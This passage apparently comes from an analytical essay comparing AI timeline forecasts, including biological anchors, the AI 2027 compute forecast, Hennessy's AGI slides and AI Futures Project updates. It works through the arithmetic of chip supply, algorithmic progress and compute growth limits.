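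Cotra's 200% is an estimate, but evidence from prices supports it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributed a factor of about 3, or a 200% gain, to algorithms. This figure is for running models and Cotra's was for training them, so the two needn't match exactly. Still, a forecast that counted only a 30% to 49% yearly gain in hardware would have missed most of the improvement.

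Critics objected that the anchors were guesses, some of them strange. Holden Karnofsky defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set early and late limits on the date. The late limit has held up better than the early one. Cotra gave only a 10% chance of reaching the threshold before 2031, a date many forecasters now include in their likely range.

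The thresholds also mattered less than the critics expected. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so dropping them barely changes the result. Faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter even less. The highest anchor is 10¹³ times the lowest, a gap that takes 34 years to cross at Cotra's growth rate and less than 13 at the later estimate. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* put different inputs into the same model and got a median of 2036, 16 years earlier than Cotra's.

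### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It extends the supply of AI computing power instead of its price, and splits the growth into two factors:

1.35 (better chips) × 1.65 (more chips) ≈ 2.2 times a year.

Dean rounds this to 2.25 and forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

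The factor of 1.35 follows Epoch AI's long-run trend and measures performance per area of silicon, so adding a second die does not count as better technology. Dean expected NVIDIA's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon, a 2.5-fold gain per area in three years.

Dean considered three possible production bottlenecks. AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, leaving plenty of room to make more silicon. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, were in tighter supply. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year but become about 1.2 times harder to use, so usable capacity would grow about 1.65 times a year (2 ÷ 1.2).

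The compute forecast also projects that the leading company's share of the stock will grow 1.5-fold a year, so that its total computing power grows 3.4-fold a year. The calculation doesn't include an estimate of the brain's power. In the scenario, AI passes the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, and the compute forecast is used to estimate how many copies of the AI a company could run. Dean considers the supply figures relatively well informed and independent of the scenario, while the later sections depend far more on AI improving as the scenario describes.

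So far, the supply of chips has matched or exceeded Dean's forecast. The AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had the combined performance of about 5.4 million H100s ($139.8 billion ÷ $26,000), or 4.4 million without the GB300's extra 4-bit speed. That is an annual pace of 18 to 22 million, while Dean had expected 11 million for all of 2025 and 25 million for 2026. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than Dean forecast.

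The forecast for training runs looks less accurate. Dean predicted that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would finish by February 2026. Grok 4 is still the largest publicly known run, at one-eighth that size, even though chips were plentiful.

### Hennessy's road to AGI

John Hennessy, the textbook's co-author, has used Epoch AI's charts to argue that hardware improvements alone won't meet the demand for compute. *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026), his slides for a January talk, covers the computing needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad reasoning at the level of a human expert. Demand for compute is growing fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs, so developers have to use more chips and train for longer, which takes more money and power.

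"Twice the growth rate" needs care. On a logarithmic scale, half of fourfold growth is a doubling each year. No chart of AI chips at a fixed precision shows sustained growth that fast, and another of Hennessy's slides says single-chip performance has followed Moore's law, or about 41% a year. At that rate, fourfold growth in compute requires

4 ÷ 1.41 = 2.8 times as much chip time every year,

or about 180 times as much after five years. The gap that worries Hennessy is therefore larger than the slide suggests, which strengthens the argument that hardware can't meet the demand by itself.

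Hennessy adds that the first decade of specialized chips is nearly over and that most of the easy gains are gone. The slides call for new algorithms, models and chip designs, and say that scaling up existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI. The only date they give is a tentative "5-10 years?", which isn't extrapolated from any trend line. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, was below 40% at the time. This was some evidence that AGI was still some way off, but a January score is a poor guide to what models could do by the end of the year.

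The slides also put a data center's power use at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. That range is 20 to 200 kilowatts, about enough for one or two racks of GPUs. The largest AI data centers are approaching a gigawatt, which is 50 million times the brain's power use.

### A forecast from the speed of research

The AI Futures Project's latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), starts from an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, rather than from a hardware trend line. METR found that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, in line with 2^0.8 = 1.74. They reckon this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

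They then extend several trends in how AI affects research. Extending the trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their older model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. Overall, they think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

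This approach uses measurements of what AI does instead of guesses about the brain, but the measurements are few and uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, the speed-up from AI could be from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. The estimate also covers only one company. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

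The group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, even with its most aggressive settings. The model calculates when "effective compute", which combines hardware and algorithms, will reach the level needed to automate programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had started setting that level from the speed-up AI gives programmers. They had previously used the length of programming task that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project had already moved the date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. These dates shifted by a year or more while the hardware trends hardly changed.

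### Compute and capability

More compute doesn't guarantee more ability, and Moravec relied on historical evidence to link the two. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI programs kept running on machines of about 1 MIPS because research budgets shrank. From 1990, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that could read text and recognize speech began to work. This timing is consistent with Moravec's argument, but better learning methods arrived in the same years and may also explain the progress.

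The evidence since 2020 is stronger because developers have deliberately trained larger models and found that they perform better. Yet ability can improve faster even when training compute does not grow faster. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models use more computation when they answer a question, and charts of training compute leave this out. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on a test of advanced science questions was associated with higher spending on running the models.

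Abilities also differ by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that well-known forecasts overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work, by a growing margin. This evidence is a good reason to distrust a single threshold for "human-level" AI, but it doesn't show that progress is slow, since the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

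### How long the lines can continue

Moravec expected exponential growth to continue despite engineers' warnings about the limits of shrinking chips. In the mid-1970s, engineers warned that chips could not shrink much below 3 micrometres, but laboratories already had solutions to those problems. Engineers gave similar warnings about 0.1 micrometres in 1996, and Moravec expected that laboratories would again have the solutions. Chips did keep shrinking, but within five years after he published this argument, growth in ordinary processor performance fell by more than half, and computing per dollar stopped doubling every year. Pessimistic forecasts have also been wrong, including one that processor performance would not double before 2038.

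Factories, electricity and money currently limit growth in AI computing more than physics does. Dean expected AI data centers to need 62 gigawatts and about $1 trillion of spending in 2027. After that, a shortage of silicon wafers would slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites a newer AI Futures Project estimate of 300 gigawatts by 2030 and extends it to 373 gigawatts in 2031, only 24% more. The most advanced chipmaking machines could support over twice that amount, but memory and packaging are likely to run short first.

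A slowdown in compute growth delays a forecast less if algorithms are also improving. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year for two years, and then only as fast as Dean's later supply of chips, 1.35 × 1.25 = 1.69-fold a year. A thousandfold gain in compute would take nine years, instead of 4.3 without the slowdown. If algorithms also improve threefold every year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take 2.9 years instead of 2.6.

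The second calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace while compute grows more slowly. But researchers need compute to test new ideas, and Dean expected experiments to take up 35% of the leading company's computing power by the end of 2027. A shortage of chips could therefore slow improvements in algorithms too.
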